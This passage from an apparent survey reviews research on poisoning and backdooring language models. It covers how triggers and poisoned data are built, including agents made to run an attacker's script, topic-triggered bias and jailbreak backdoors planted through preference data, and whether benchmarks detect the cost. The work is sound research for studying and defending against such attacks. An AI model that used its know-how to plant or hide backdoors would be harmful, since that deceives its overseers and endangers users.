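| LAMBADA | 68.8 | 69.1 | +0.3 |
| LogiQA | 23.0 | 22.0 | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 75.8 | 75.6 | −0.2 |
| SciQ | 91.1 | 91.7 | +0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 62.6 | 62.6 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | 49.6 | 49.7 | +0.1 |

The differences range from −1.0 to +0.6 points and average about −0.04. The largest loss is on LogiQA, where both models score below the 25% expected from guessing. LogiQA's test set has 651 questions, so one point is six or seven answers. When the researchers reran LogiQA on the clean model, it scored 1.5 points higher than the published result, a bigger change than the poison made to any of the eight scores.

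With the usual test set sizes, the unpaired formula from the previous section gives the average difference a standard error of about 0.6 points and a 95% interval from −1.1 to +1.0 points. A paired analysis would probably narrow the interval considerably, since two models that share 142,000 training steps should make mostly the same mistakes. The benchmarks therefore rule out an average loss of much more than a point for this model.

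The 995 clean steps limit what we can conclude from this. Souly and colleagues found that attack success declined slowly during the clean training, and they call the remaining backdoor only "somewhat successful". The benchmarked model therefore had a weakened backdoor and time to recover from any damage. Its scores are relevant to attacks in which the poisoned documents appear before the end of pretraining, but they don't measure the poison's initial effect on the model.

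The poison was also mild. Each poisoned sample was a 2,048-token passage in which the trigger appeared at a random point and a German translation replaced the next 300 tokens. Most of each sample was still ordinary text, and even the German was meaningful. Random gibberish might interfere more with a model's other abilities, but the researchers did not publish benchmark scores for the gibberish models.

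Hu and colleagues provide the most informative benchmark comparison, because they trained both the poisoned models and the controls from scratch. They used the architecture of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and trained each model on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. They wanted to produce agents, models whose output a computer executes as commands. When the trigger appears, the backdoored agent issues a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script.

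The experiments used two triggers, a rare string of characters and file paths containing a particular company's name. They also used two kinds of poison, transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour and ordinary-looking documents that state the rule in prose. With three seeds for each combination, there were 12 poisoned models of each size at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and one unpoisoned model of each size.

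After pretraining, the researchers averaged each model's scores on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA and WinoGrande. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, so a model could not lose points by failing to write the letter of its answer. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned model 58.3%. At the other two sizes, the poisoned models' average was also within one point of the unpoisoned model's.

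The single control limits the precision of this comparison. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the benchmark average between training runs that differ only in their seed. If the 12 poisoned models differ from one another only by chance, the standard deviation of the difference between their mean and one control is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{12}} \approx 1.04\,\sigma.$$

Adding more poisoned models could never bring the uncertainty in this comparison below $\sigma$, but two more controls would have reduced it to about $0.65\,\sigma$. With only one control, nobody can estimate how far it is from a typical unpoisoned model, so the 0.2-point advantage is not evidence of a gain, or even evidence against a small loss.

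Pooling also hides differences between the 12 models. The poison that demonstrated the behaviour barely worked. After all later training, the 4-billion-parameter models trained on it issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on only 3.2% of prompts with the company name and 0.0% of prompts with the rare string. Half of the pooled models therefore had almost no working backdoor. If only the three models with the most effective combination of poison and trigger had each lost a full point, the pooled average would have fallen by 0.25 points. A large loss in a few models is less likely, however, because Hu and colleagues also plotted the five benchmarks separately and found that the poisoned models stayed close to the control on each, although WinoGrande scores were near chance.

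Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, report a similar result at a lower poisoning rate. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. They constructed poisoned text that teaches a model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. They report that poisoning less than 0.005% of tokens was enough and that performance on language-model benchmarks did not degrade. The abstract gives no benchmark scores, so a reader can't tell from it how small a loss the tests could have detected.

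None of the three teams that trained OLMo, Pythia or Qwen3 models reported clean perplexity. Measuring it would have taken little compute, because it only requires running the finished models on held-out text, and it could have revealed declines too small to show on benchmarks where small models often score close to chance.

### Performance after post-training

Most people use a model only after post-training, which includes instruction tuning and the stages that follow. A backdoor could do harm during post-training even if benchmarks run after pretraining show no drop, for example by making the model worse at learning from the later data.

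Hu and colleagues tested this by giving the poisoned models and the controls the same clean post-training. It began with instruction tuning on about 150,000 examples, roughly half of them about working in a command-line terminal, followed by preference training on safety judgments and then reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. Because the data in these stages was identical, the comparison does not mix the effect of the poison with the effects of other data changes, as the Llama results in the previous section did.

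The researchers then gave the models 300 clean requests in plain English and compared each command the models wrote with a reference answer. They measured first-token accuracy, the share of commands whose first token matches the reference, and exact-match accuracy, the share that match it completely. They reported these results for the models whose poison stated the rule in prose. At 4 billion parameters, six poisoned models averaged 67.2% first-token accuracy, against 64.6% for the control, and 11.5% exact-match accuracy, against 11.9% for the control.

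With 300 requests, neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Treating each poisoned average as the score of a single model gives unpaired 95% intervals of −5 to +10 points for first-token accuracy and −5.5 to +4.7 points for exact matches. The control exactly matched the reference on about 36 of the 300 requests, and the observed difference of 0.4 points is about one request. A poisoned model that produced a third fewer exact matches would have scored four points lower, which is still inside the interval. These intervals leave out variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from a single control.

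Both measures are also worse tests than running the commands and checking the results. Exact matching rejects some correct answers, because different commands can do the same job. First-token accuracy accepts some wrong ones, because a command can start with the right program and then delete the wrong file.

With the company name as the trigger, an average of 50.9% of individual answers from three 4-billion-parameter models contained the attacker's command. With the rare string, the average for three other models of the same size was 1.8%. The accuracy scores therefore pool three models that had an effective backdoor with three in which it seldom worked. Separate scores for the first three would better show how a successful attack affects accuracy.

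Hu and colleagues conclude that testing capabilities on clean inputs gives no hint of the backdoor. Their results support this for the abilities they tested, within the precision of those tests. They ran the general benchmarks only before post-training and tested only terminal commands afterwards, so they did not measure whether the finished agents had become worse at general knowledge or conversation, or refused more harmless requests.

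### Near-trigger errors and leakage

Poisoned data can also make a backdoor too broad, so that it activates on inputs it should ignore. Souly and colleagues tested this by training three Pythia checkpoints, from early, midway and late in pretraining, on up to ten batches of only poisoned samples. The models never switched to German more often on text without any trigger, but near-trigger accuracy fell, meaning that they switched more often on text with something similar to the trigger.

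The researchers then continued training the late version on clean text. Near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while attack success declined much more slowly. In other runs, where they mixed poisoned samples with clean ones, the models they checked had not lost near-trigger accuracy. One possible explanation is that batches of only poisoned samples contain few unusual strings that should have no effect. Clean text contains many, and training on it may lead the model to narrow its rule for what counts as a trigger.

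Souly and colleagues point out that attackers have a reason to poison data early in training, because the later clean data makes the backdoor harder to detect. A tester who measures near-trigger accuracy immediately after the poisoned batches will overestimate the finished model's error rate. The benchmark scores above have the reverse problem, since they come from a model that had already recovered.

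Errors of this kind matter more for an agent, because a single leak can run an attacker's script on the user's computer. Hu and colleagues found that none of the poisoned models issued the attacker's command on the 300 clean requests from the accuracy test, at any stage of post-training. They also used 1,000 terminal tasks from the tests of the rare-string trigger, with the trigger removed. The models whose poison stated the rule in prose leaked in at most 0.04% of answers to the bare tasks, and in at most 0.06% when the task came with a short message containing a harmless identifier in place of the trigger. The unpoisoned models never issued the command, so the poison caused these leaks.

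A leakage rate of 0.06%, or about one answer in 1,700, is too low for any benchmark in these studies to detect. But if an agent leaked independently at that rate in each of 1,000 commands, the chance of at least one leak would be $1-0.9994^{1000}$, or about 45%. A backdoor's effect on clean inputs could therefore be serious for a user even if it is negligible on a benchmark. The 0.06% rate is the highest the researchers observed for any group of models, and most groups had lower rates.

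The true leakage rate in everyday use could also be higher than these tests suggest. When Hu and colleagues assembled the 1,000 tasks, they rejected any that might act as a trigger on their own, such as requests to download or install something. This helps measure attack success because it separates the trigger's effect from the request's. But it also means the leakage tests omit the ordinary requests that most resemble the attacker's command, and people often ask agents to install software.

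There is less evidence about the more effective trigger, file paths containing a company's name. The researchers tested each poisoned model only on the prompts for its own trigger, and they ran the trigger-free tasks only on the rare-string models. They tested the path-based backdoor for leakage only on the 300 clean requests. None of the model's 32 answers to any of these requests contained the command, which gives a Wilson interval of 0 to 1.3% for the share of requests that leak. The triggered prompts for this backdoor were all requests to set something up. Without a near-trigger test, such as repeating those requests with another company's name in the path, one can't tell how much the models respond to the name and how much to the kind of request.

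### A larger gap in diffusion language models

The models discussed so far write one token after another. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes, in no fixed order. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models of this type, with 139 million parameters, on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They used poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2.5%.

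The study compared two attacks. The simpler one changes only the data, by adding the trigger and the attacker's chosen output to some training examples. The other, ShadowMask, also changes how the model learns from the poisoned examples, so the attacker has to control the training procedure and hand over a finished model. Neither attack produced leaks in the tests without a trigger.

To measure the quality of ordinary output, Cao and colleagues had each model write 128 texts without the trigger and computed their perplexity under GPT-2 Large. The clean models' texts had a generation perplexity of 11.74 for WikiText-103 and 11.24 for OpenWebText. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, they write, ShadowMask "preserves 87% of clean model PPL". They probably mean that the clean perplexity is 87% of the poisoned one, which would put the poisoned model's perplexity at about 13.5 on WikiText-103 or 12.9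 on OpenWebText. That would be an increase of 15%, or 0.14 nats per token. Taken literally, the phrase would mean that poisoning lowered the perplexity, which would be an improvement.

This is the largest apparent cost in any of these pretraining studies, but the controls did not match. The poisoned models trained for 75,000 steps. The clean models trained for 100,000 steps on WikiText-103 and 200,000 on OpenWebText. Some or all of the gap could therefore come from the shorter training. The mismatch also affects clean perplexity on held-out text, where the clean models reach 5.61 and 6.42. (For diffusion models, researchers calculate this figure from an upper bound on the loss, so it is not directly comparable with the perplexity of ordinary language models.)

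A better comparison should be easy to make. Cao and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so a clean model saved at 75,000 steps would be a reasonable control. They mention starting another experiment from a clean model trained for that many steps.

This problem does not affect the comparison between the two attacks, because both sets of poisoned models were trained for the same length of time. Cao and colleagues report that, across their settings, ShadowMask preserved the quality of ordinary text better than the data-only attack and achieved higher attack success. The usual trade-off between attack success and clean performance therefore depends on the method as well as the poisoning rate. An attacker who controls the training procedure may be able to improve both at once, so the data-only figures are the relevant ones for an attacker who only plants documents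 on the web.

The same researchers made a better-matched comparison by fine-tuning LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, on a set of instructions. They trained one version on clean data and another with ShadowMask, whose backdoor worked on every triggered prompt they tried. A separate language model graded the answers to 256 clean prompts from 1 to 5, with a grade of at least 4 counted as a pass. The clean version passed on 85.31% of the prompts, the backdoored one on 82.03%, and another backdoored version, with an emoji as its trigger, on 82.81%. The 3.3-point loss from the clean version to the first backdoored one has an unpaired standard error of 3.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of almost ten points to a gain of three.

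## The cost of poisoned instruction and task fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small, so a few hundred poisoned examples make up a much larger share of the data than they would in pretraining. Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with answers, has 52,000 examples, so poisoning 1% of it takes only 520. Researchers who poison fine-tuning data typically use rates between 1% and 10%. Developers also tend to train on the same examples several times, including the poisoned ones. The backdoored Pythia model from the previous section trained on clean text for 995 steps after the poison, but a fine-tuned model often gets no later clean training to help it recover.

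Fine-tuning on clean data also changes benchmark scores, as it did for Souly and colleagues' unpoisoned Llama control, so comparing a backdoored model with the original model can easily hide or exaggerate the harm a backdoor does to scores. An early study that found substantial losses made this comparison.

### Damage to tasks outside the fine-tuning data

People use one language model for many tasks by changing the prompt. With in-context learning, the prompt contains a few solved examples, such as translations or film reviews with a verdict, and the model continues the pattern. An attacker who backdoors one task therefore has to leave the others intact. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured clean-task accuracy on the task the backdoor targeted and, separately, performance on "auxiliary" tasks that were not in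 the fine-tuning data.

The experiments used three openly available models, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. Each model was backdoored separately for four classification tasks, which gave twelve backdoored models. The tasks were to identify the sentiment of film reviews (SST2, two labels), the topic of news articles (AG News, four labels), the subject of encyclopedia entries (DBPedia, 14 labels) and the type of answer a question calls for (TREC, six labels). The fine-tuning data for each backdoored model combined clean examples of the target task with examples that contained the trigger and carried the attacker's label.

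Ordinary fine-tuning would only reduce the model's errors on this mixture. Kandpal and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$L(\hat\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_{\hat\theta}(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original parameters and $\hat\theta$ for the new ones. The first term is small when the model gives clean examples their correct labels and triggered examples the attacker's label. The second term grows with the distance between the new parameters and the old, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This term is included because a model whose parameters have barely moved should still be able to do what it could before.

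The table gives the results in percent, with changes from the original model in percentage points. The fifth column averages the changes on the three classification tasks that the backdoor did not target. The last column shows the change in BLEU on German-to-English translation. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original models had BLEU scores of 17.7, 24.3 and 28.5, in order of size.

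| Target task | Model size | Attack success | Target-task accuracy (change) | Mean change on other classification tasks | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 1.3B | 48 | 89 (+9) | +1.7 | −5.8 |
| SST2 | 2.7B | 99 | 84 (+18) | +6.3 | −2.6 |
| SST2 | 6B | 100 | 91 (−1) | −7.3 | −16.8 |
| AG News | 1.3B | 62 | 79 (+14) | −0.3 | −3.1 |
| AG News | 2.7B | 90 | 60 (+13) | +3.7 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 6B | 59 | 77 (−5) | −19.3 | −9.5 |
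| DBPedia | 1.3B | 2 | 15 (−24) | −9.3 | −2.1 |
| DBPedia | 2.7B | 9 | 87 (+22) | +3.0 | −2.1 |
| DBPedia | 6B | 81 | 94 (+19) | −11.7 | −8.6 |
| TREC | 1.3B | 59 | 69 (+20) | +7.7 | +0.3 |
| TREC | 2.7B | 37 | 71 (+53) | +2.7 | −1.4 |
| TREC | 6B | 100 | 86 (+32) | −3.3 | −7.9 |

Accuracy on the target task rose in nine of the twelve models. Kandpal and colleagues attribute this to the clean examples in the fine-tuning data. The original models had only the four solved examples in the prompt. A control fine-tuned on the clean examples alone would have had the same advantage and might have gained even more, so the increases don't rule out a loss of accuracy from the backdoor.

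GPT-J, the largest model, lost the most on the other tasks. Averaged over its four backdoors, it lost 10.4 points on the other classification tasks and 10.7 BLEU, more than a third of its translation score. The 1.3B model's average on those classification tasks hardly changed, and the 2.7B model's rose by about 4 points. Both lost a little under 3 BLEU. Part of the difference may come from how far each model's scores could fall. On TREC, the 2.7B model started at 18%, about what guessing among six labels would give, while GPT-J started at 54%.

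Kandpal and colleagues write that most models kept at least 75% of their original performance on auxiliary tasks. In their table, seven of the twelve models did so on every auxiliary task. The other five include all four versions of GPT-J, each of which kept less than 75% of its original translation performance. The GPT-J version with the sentiment backdoor kept only 41% of its BLEU score.

Reporting a backdoored model's score as a percentage of the original score can also make a loss look smaller than it is. Two of the backdoored 2.7B models fell from 66% to 52% on SST2, so they kept 79% of their original score. But guessing gets about half of the SST2 reviews right, so their margin over chance fell from about 16 points to about 2.

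The backdoors themselves probably did not cause most of this damage. Training a model to answer one kind of question with a one-word label could weaken its translation even without poison, and the study had no model with the same fine-tuning but no poison. The losses also were not consistently larger where the attacks worked better. In GPT-J, the AG News backdoor worked on only 59% of triggered inputs but came with the largest average loss on other classification tasks, while the TREC backdoor worked on all of them and came with the smallest. In the two smaller models, the DBPedia backdoor barely worked, but accuracy on SST2 still fell by 17 and 14 points.

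A separate experiment on removing backdoors shows how much fine-tuning alone can change a score. Kandpal and colleagues took a backdoored 2.7B model with 93% accuracy on its target task and trained it further on ordinary, unpoisoned text. Its accuracy fell to 87% after training on a collection of books and to 73% after training on Wikipedia articles, ten points below the original model's 83%.

How much the penalty helped is also unknown, because the researchers did not report auxiliary scores for models trained without it. They compared training with and without the penalty only on attack success, and found that the penalty made the backdoor work with a wider range of prompt wordings. The penalty treats all parameters alike, although a small change to some may harm translation more than a large change to others. Using it also requires control over the training procedure, which an attacker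 who only plants data doesn't have.

### Answer quality after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning covers many kinds of request, so it should be less likely to make a model forget everything but one task. The studies from 2023 also had better controls. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca after replacing 1% of the examples with poisoned ones. Their triggers were topics. When a user asked about Joe Biden, for example, one model was supposed to answer as if the request had included a hidden instruction to be negative about him.

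They compared each backdoored model with ordinary Alpaca and with a stricter control, a model trained on the same added questions about the trigger topic, such as Joe Biden, but with normal answers. This control therefore differed from the backdoored model only in the hidden behaviour.

Yan and colleagues measured the cost on clean inputs by having GPT-4 rate answers to 218 general instructions from 1 to 10. Six of their seven backdoors gave the model a positive or negative bias on one of three topics, and the seventh inserted a line of code into Python programs. The backdoored models scored between 5.0 and 5.2, the stricter controls between 5.1 and 5.3, and ordinary Alpaca 5.1. On average, the backdoored models scored 0.09 points below their stricter controls and level with ordinary Alpaca.

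Five of the seven scored below their control and none scored above it, but this is weak evidence of a small loss. The comparisons are not independent, because the positive and negative backdoors for a topic share one control, and they are imprecise, because the published ratings are rounded to a tenth of a point. Yan and colleagues published no standard errors. If the difference between two models' ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, the standard error for 218 questions would be 0.14, and an average difference of 0.09 would be well within it. On that assumption, the test could rule out a loss of half a point but not a loss of a tenth.

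The same study's HumanEval scores measure performance on triggered inputs, not the clean cost, because Python was the code backdoor's trigger. On this set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests, the backdoored model solved 12.8% at the first attempt, against 11.6% for the stricter control and 9.8% for ordinary Alpaca. The attacker's line appeared in 39.6% of the backdoored model's answers, but it only prints a message, so a program could contain it and still pass the tests. Java questions were a better test of precision because they resemble the trigger without matching it. The line appeared in 3.0% of those answers, a near-trigger accuracy of 97%. Yan and colleagues call this negligible compared with the effect on Python, but a Java programmer would notice a stray message in one answer out of 33.

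Quality did fall on triggered inputs for the biased topics. The model with a negative bias on Joe Biden averaged 5.3 on questions about him, while its control averaged 7.1. The teacher model that wrote the training answers lost a similar amount, 2.1 points, when the researchers explicitly told it to be negative, so the drop seems to come from the biased answers themselves. On a general test set with many questions about the trigger topic, the drop would look like a loss of ability.

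### Benchmark scores and fluency

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5, an older Google language model, on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 tasks that were absent from the training data. The backdoor was meant to make the model fail at any task when a particular phrase appeared. Without the phrase, the poisoned model scored 47.4 on the benchmark's measures, which check whether answers match or overlap with a reference, while an unpoisoned baseline scored 46.24.

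That advantage of 1.2 points is probably due to chance. Repeated training runs with the same attack gave very different results on triggered inputs. When Wan and colleagues spread the poison over 18 tasks, the drop in performance ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points. They reported no such range for clean inputs, so it is unclear how much the 47.4 would vary between runs. In a second set of experiments, where the trigger made models classify negative texts as positive, they reported that ordinary test accuracy was "completely unaffected" but gave no figures.

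The researchers saw no loss of accuracy from the poison itself, but they do give figures for the loss from defending against this second attack. Removing the 6.3% of training examples on which the model did worst eliminated half of the poison and lowered validation accuracy by 3.0%. Stopping training after two passes through the data instead of ten lowered it by 4.5%, and training with a tenth of the learning rate lowered it by 8.0%.

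*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports a larger set of fluency measurements. The researchers fine-tuned three of Meta's open OPT models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. One attack taught the models to mention McDonald's in their answers, and another taught them to refuse ordinary requests. The control was closely matched because every model trained on the same 52,000 instructions, and only the answers to the poisoned ones differed. But these attacks were not backdoors, because neither had a particular trigger. Both were meant to affect ordinary requests, so no test of the models can fully separate a loss of ability from the intended behaviour.

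Text from the unpoisoned models had a generation perplexity of 3.78, 2.91 and 2.55, from the smallest model to the largest, as scored by Vicuna-7B, another chat model. When 10% of the training answers mentioned McDonald's, the figures rose to 4.15, 3.18 and 2.78, an increase of 9% to 10% at every size, or about 0.09 nats per token. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the increases were 3%, 1% and less than 1%.

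These increases don't necessarily mean that the models had become worse at writing. The poisoned training answers had a perplexity of 4.86, compared with 3.90 for the original answers to the same instructions, so a model that successfully imitated the poisoned answers would also produce less predictable text. The hand-written version of the refusal attack, which used one stock sentence for every refusal, raised perplexity by 15% to 25% at the 10% rate. It also lowered a measure of how closely answers relate to the question, from about 0.68 to 0.59. That drop would be expected if the attack worked, because a stock refusal has little to do with the question.

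The study's benchmark scores could hardly have revealed a loss. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, the unpoisoned 1.3B model scored 25.39% and the poisoned ones between 25.25% and 25.36%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded the models' answers in 80 two-part conversations from 1 to 10, the unpoisoned model averaged 2.03 and the poisoned ones between 1.94 and 2.14. For the poisoned model with the lowest average, the published standard deviations give a 95% interval for the difference from the unpoisoned model that runs from a loss of about 0.5 points to a gain of 0.3. A loss of 0.5 would be about half of the unpoisoned model's margin above the lowest possible grade.

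One of the models was trained on data in which 10% of the examples had varied, plausible refusals as responses. GPT-4 gave it an MT-Bench score of 2.14, slightly higher than the unpoisoned model's, so any extra refusals didn't show up in the score. Instruction-following results from a model this weak are poor evidence about whether poisoning lowers scores in the much more capable chat models people use now.

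### Poisoned code completion

Code-completion models continue partly written programs. Their clean perplexity is easier to interpret than that of instruction-tuned models, because both fine-tuning and testing use ordinary code. Two studies measured clean perplexity on CodeGen, a family of open code-generation models, and both compared the poisoned models with models fine-tuned on clean code.

*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) compares poisoned models of several sizes with controls trained for one pass with identical settings. The controls used the same clean data without the added poison, so they trained on slightly less data in total. The poisoning rate was 2% for most attacks and 10% for one. The poisoned models' mean and median perplexity on test code stayed within 0.01 of the control. The study gives this difference in percentage points, which is unclear because perplexity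 isn't a percentage. If it means perplexity points, the difference would be at most about 0.3% for a model with a perplexity of 3, or 0.003 nats per token. That would be a far finer measurement than any benchmark score from the instruction-tuning studies.

The researchers also generated 200 answers to each HumanEval problem and found only marginal differences, which they attributed to random sampling. But they suspect that suggestions get worse in programs that heavily use the functions their attacks targeted. Averages over a general test set would dilute a loss confined to such programs.

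The HumanEval results in *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) are less uniform. They come from the smallest CodeGen model, with 350 million parameters, after one to three epochs of fine-tuning. HumanEval measures pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts passes the tests. The table gives the scores in percent, averaged across attacks for the poisoned models.

| Passes through the data | Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@50 |
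|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Clean | 4.54 | 9.37 | 13.19 |
| One | Poisoned | 5.59 | 9.89 | 14.22 |
| Three | Clean | 4.50 | 10.85 | 17.68 |
| Three | Poisoned | 5.29 | 9.64 | 14.63 |

After one pass, the poisoned models were ahead on all three measures. After three passes, they were still ahead with one attempt but 3 points behind with 50. Longer training on poisoned data may have made their answers less varied, so that extra attempts helped less, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap at 50 attempts corresponds to 5 of the 164 problems, and treating each score as that of a single model gives an unpaired 95% interval from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 5.

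Perplexity on 10,000 Python files showed no harm from the poison compared with either the original model or clean fine-tuning. This is consistent with a loss at 50 attempts, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing code, whereas pass@50 depends on how many different solutions it can produce. Fendley and colleagues' definition allows for several clean performance metrics, and these results illustrate why one might not be enough.

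### Safety and leakage in newer experiments

Two matched comparisons, by Souly and colleagues on Llama (2025) and by Cao and colleagues on a diffusion model (2026), broadly agree with the instruction-tuning results from 2023 but are not much more precise. Neither found losses as large as GPT-J's or used fine-tuning data as narrow as GPT-J's.

Differences in models, attacks and tests make it hard to combine these studies. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) offers a standard procedure for carrying out and evaluating many kinds of attack. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, its key findings include that the attacks are generally effective and that larger models might be more vulnerable to some of them. These findings don't show how much performance a model loses when an attack succeeds, although a shared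 procedure would make it easier to train a matched control for every attack.

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) examined whether poisoning makes a model less safe on inputs without the trigger, which general benchmarks don't measure. Each poisoned example was a harmful request followed by a trigger word and answered only with "Sure". They added an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, and filled the rest of the dataset with harmless instructions. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

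With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the 1-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to around 80% of harmful requests with the trigger and to fewer than 15% without it. The only baseline for the untriggered rate is the original model, which scored zero by construction because Tan and colleagues tested only requests it had refused. If its answers involved any randomness, the original model might have complied with a few of these requests on a second run. Clean fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so without a matched control one can't tell how much of the increase comes from the poison.

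Dataset size affected this side effect more than it affected the backdoor. Once the data contained more than about 50 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 almost always answered triggered requests with "Sure" and then stopped, without giving any harmful content. This held for datasets of both 1,000 and 2,500 examples. Without the trigger, it gave unsafe answers about 15% of the time with 1,000 examples and close to 0% with 2,500. An attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned examples might therefore do less collateral damage in a larger dataset. But OpenAI's service sets the learning rate automatically based on the dataset, so the two models may also have been trained with different learning rates.

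Leakage of the word "Sure", by contrast, varied widely between runs when there were few poisoned examples, especially if the trigger was a common word such as "make", and fell to nearly zero at 100 or more. More poison made the backdoor more precise, although a higher poisoning rate is usually expected to do more harm on clean inputs. The added refusals are a likely reason, since they increased with the number of poisoned examples and taught the model what to do when the trigger was absent. Tan and colleagues measured how often the models became unsafe without the trigger, but not whether they became less useful. They did not run a general test such as MT-Bench or IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions about length and format.

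## The cost of poisoned preference data and reward models

In preference training, annotators compare two answers to each prompt and choose the better one. An attacker among them can add a trigger to some prompts and choose the worse answer.

Developers can train on these pairs in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Training minimises

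$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores much higher. The language model then learns to write answers with higher scores, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the model it started as.

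Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to the same answer. The setting $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to that copy.

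When developers use a reward model, poisoning can make it worse at judging clean comparisons and can also make the final language model worse at its tasks. Either can happen without the other, so a tester has to measure both. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so only the final model needs to be tested.

### Accuracy of poisoned reward models

The early result comes from Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which people had judged which of two answers was less harmful. In a share of the comparisons, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the reward model would learn to prefer the harmful answer whenever the trigger was present. They built reward models from Llama 2 at two sizes and trained one control of each size on the original labels. The controls are well matched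 because swapping labels doesn't change the number of comparisons.

The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the less harmful answer, in percent. Guessing would score 50%.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, clean | 7B, with trigger | 13B, clean | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
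| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212, was enough to make the reward models prefer the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger was present. On clean comparisons, the poisoned 7B models scored 0.9 to 1.5 points above their control, and the 13B models scored between 1.6 points below theirs and 0.4 above. With about 2,200 test comparisons, the unpaired standard error of each difference is about 1.3 points, so none of the differences is distinguishable from zero. The 13B models also didn't lose more accuracy with more poison, scoring 1.6 points below their control at the lowest poisoning rate and 1.4 below at the highest.

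The small gain at 7B probably arose because the single control happened to score slightly low. Rando and Tramèr trained 11 more 7B reward models, poisoning only the most harmful conversations or only those on one topic, and these scored between 73.3% and 74.8% on clean comparisons. All 17 poisoned models therefore scored higher than the control, and it seems unlikely that every kind of poison improved the reward model.

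For the 13B model with 10% poison, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.1, so the test can't rule out a loss of about 15% of the control's margin over guessing. A large loss would be surprising, though, because the swapped comparisons may still be useful for training. Once a reward model has learned that the trigger reverses the preference, it can still learn from a swapped pair which answer is more harmful.

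Accuracy is also a limited measure of harm because it counts only which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. A poisoned reward model could rank clean pairs as well as before and still score some kinds of answer far too highly, and the language model would learn to produce more of them.

### The language model after reinforcement learning

Rando and Tramèr then used their 7B reward models to train language models of both sizes with PPO. Passing the backdoor on to the language models was much harder than planting it in the reward model. It required poisoning at least 5% of the comparisons, although 3% was enough if they trained for two passes instead of one or confined the poisoned comparisons to a single topic.

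In the main experiments, then, only the models with 5% and 10% poison are useful for measuring how a working backdoor affects performance on clean inputs. The researchers collected the models' answers to 224 prompts without the trigger and scored the answers for harmlessness with a 7B reward model trained on clean data. They report that the average score held steady as the poisoning rate rose, at both model sizes. The comparison includes suitable controls, which were trained with PPO on unpoisoned data.

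The paper plots the scores without giving averages, so a reader can't calculate the exact difference. With 224 answers from each model, an unpaired 95% interval for the difference would be about ±0.19 standard deviations of the scores. An unpaired comparison could miss a smaller decline, though a paired analysis might find it.

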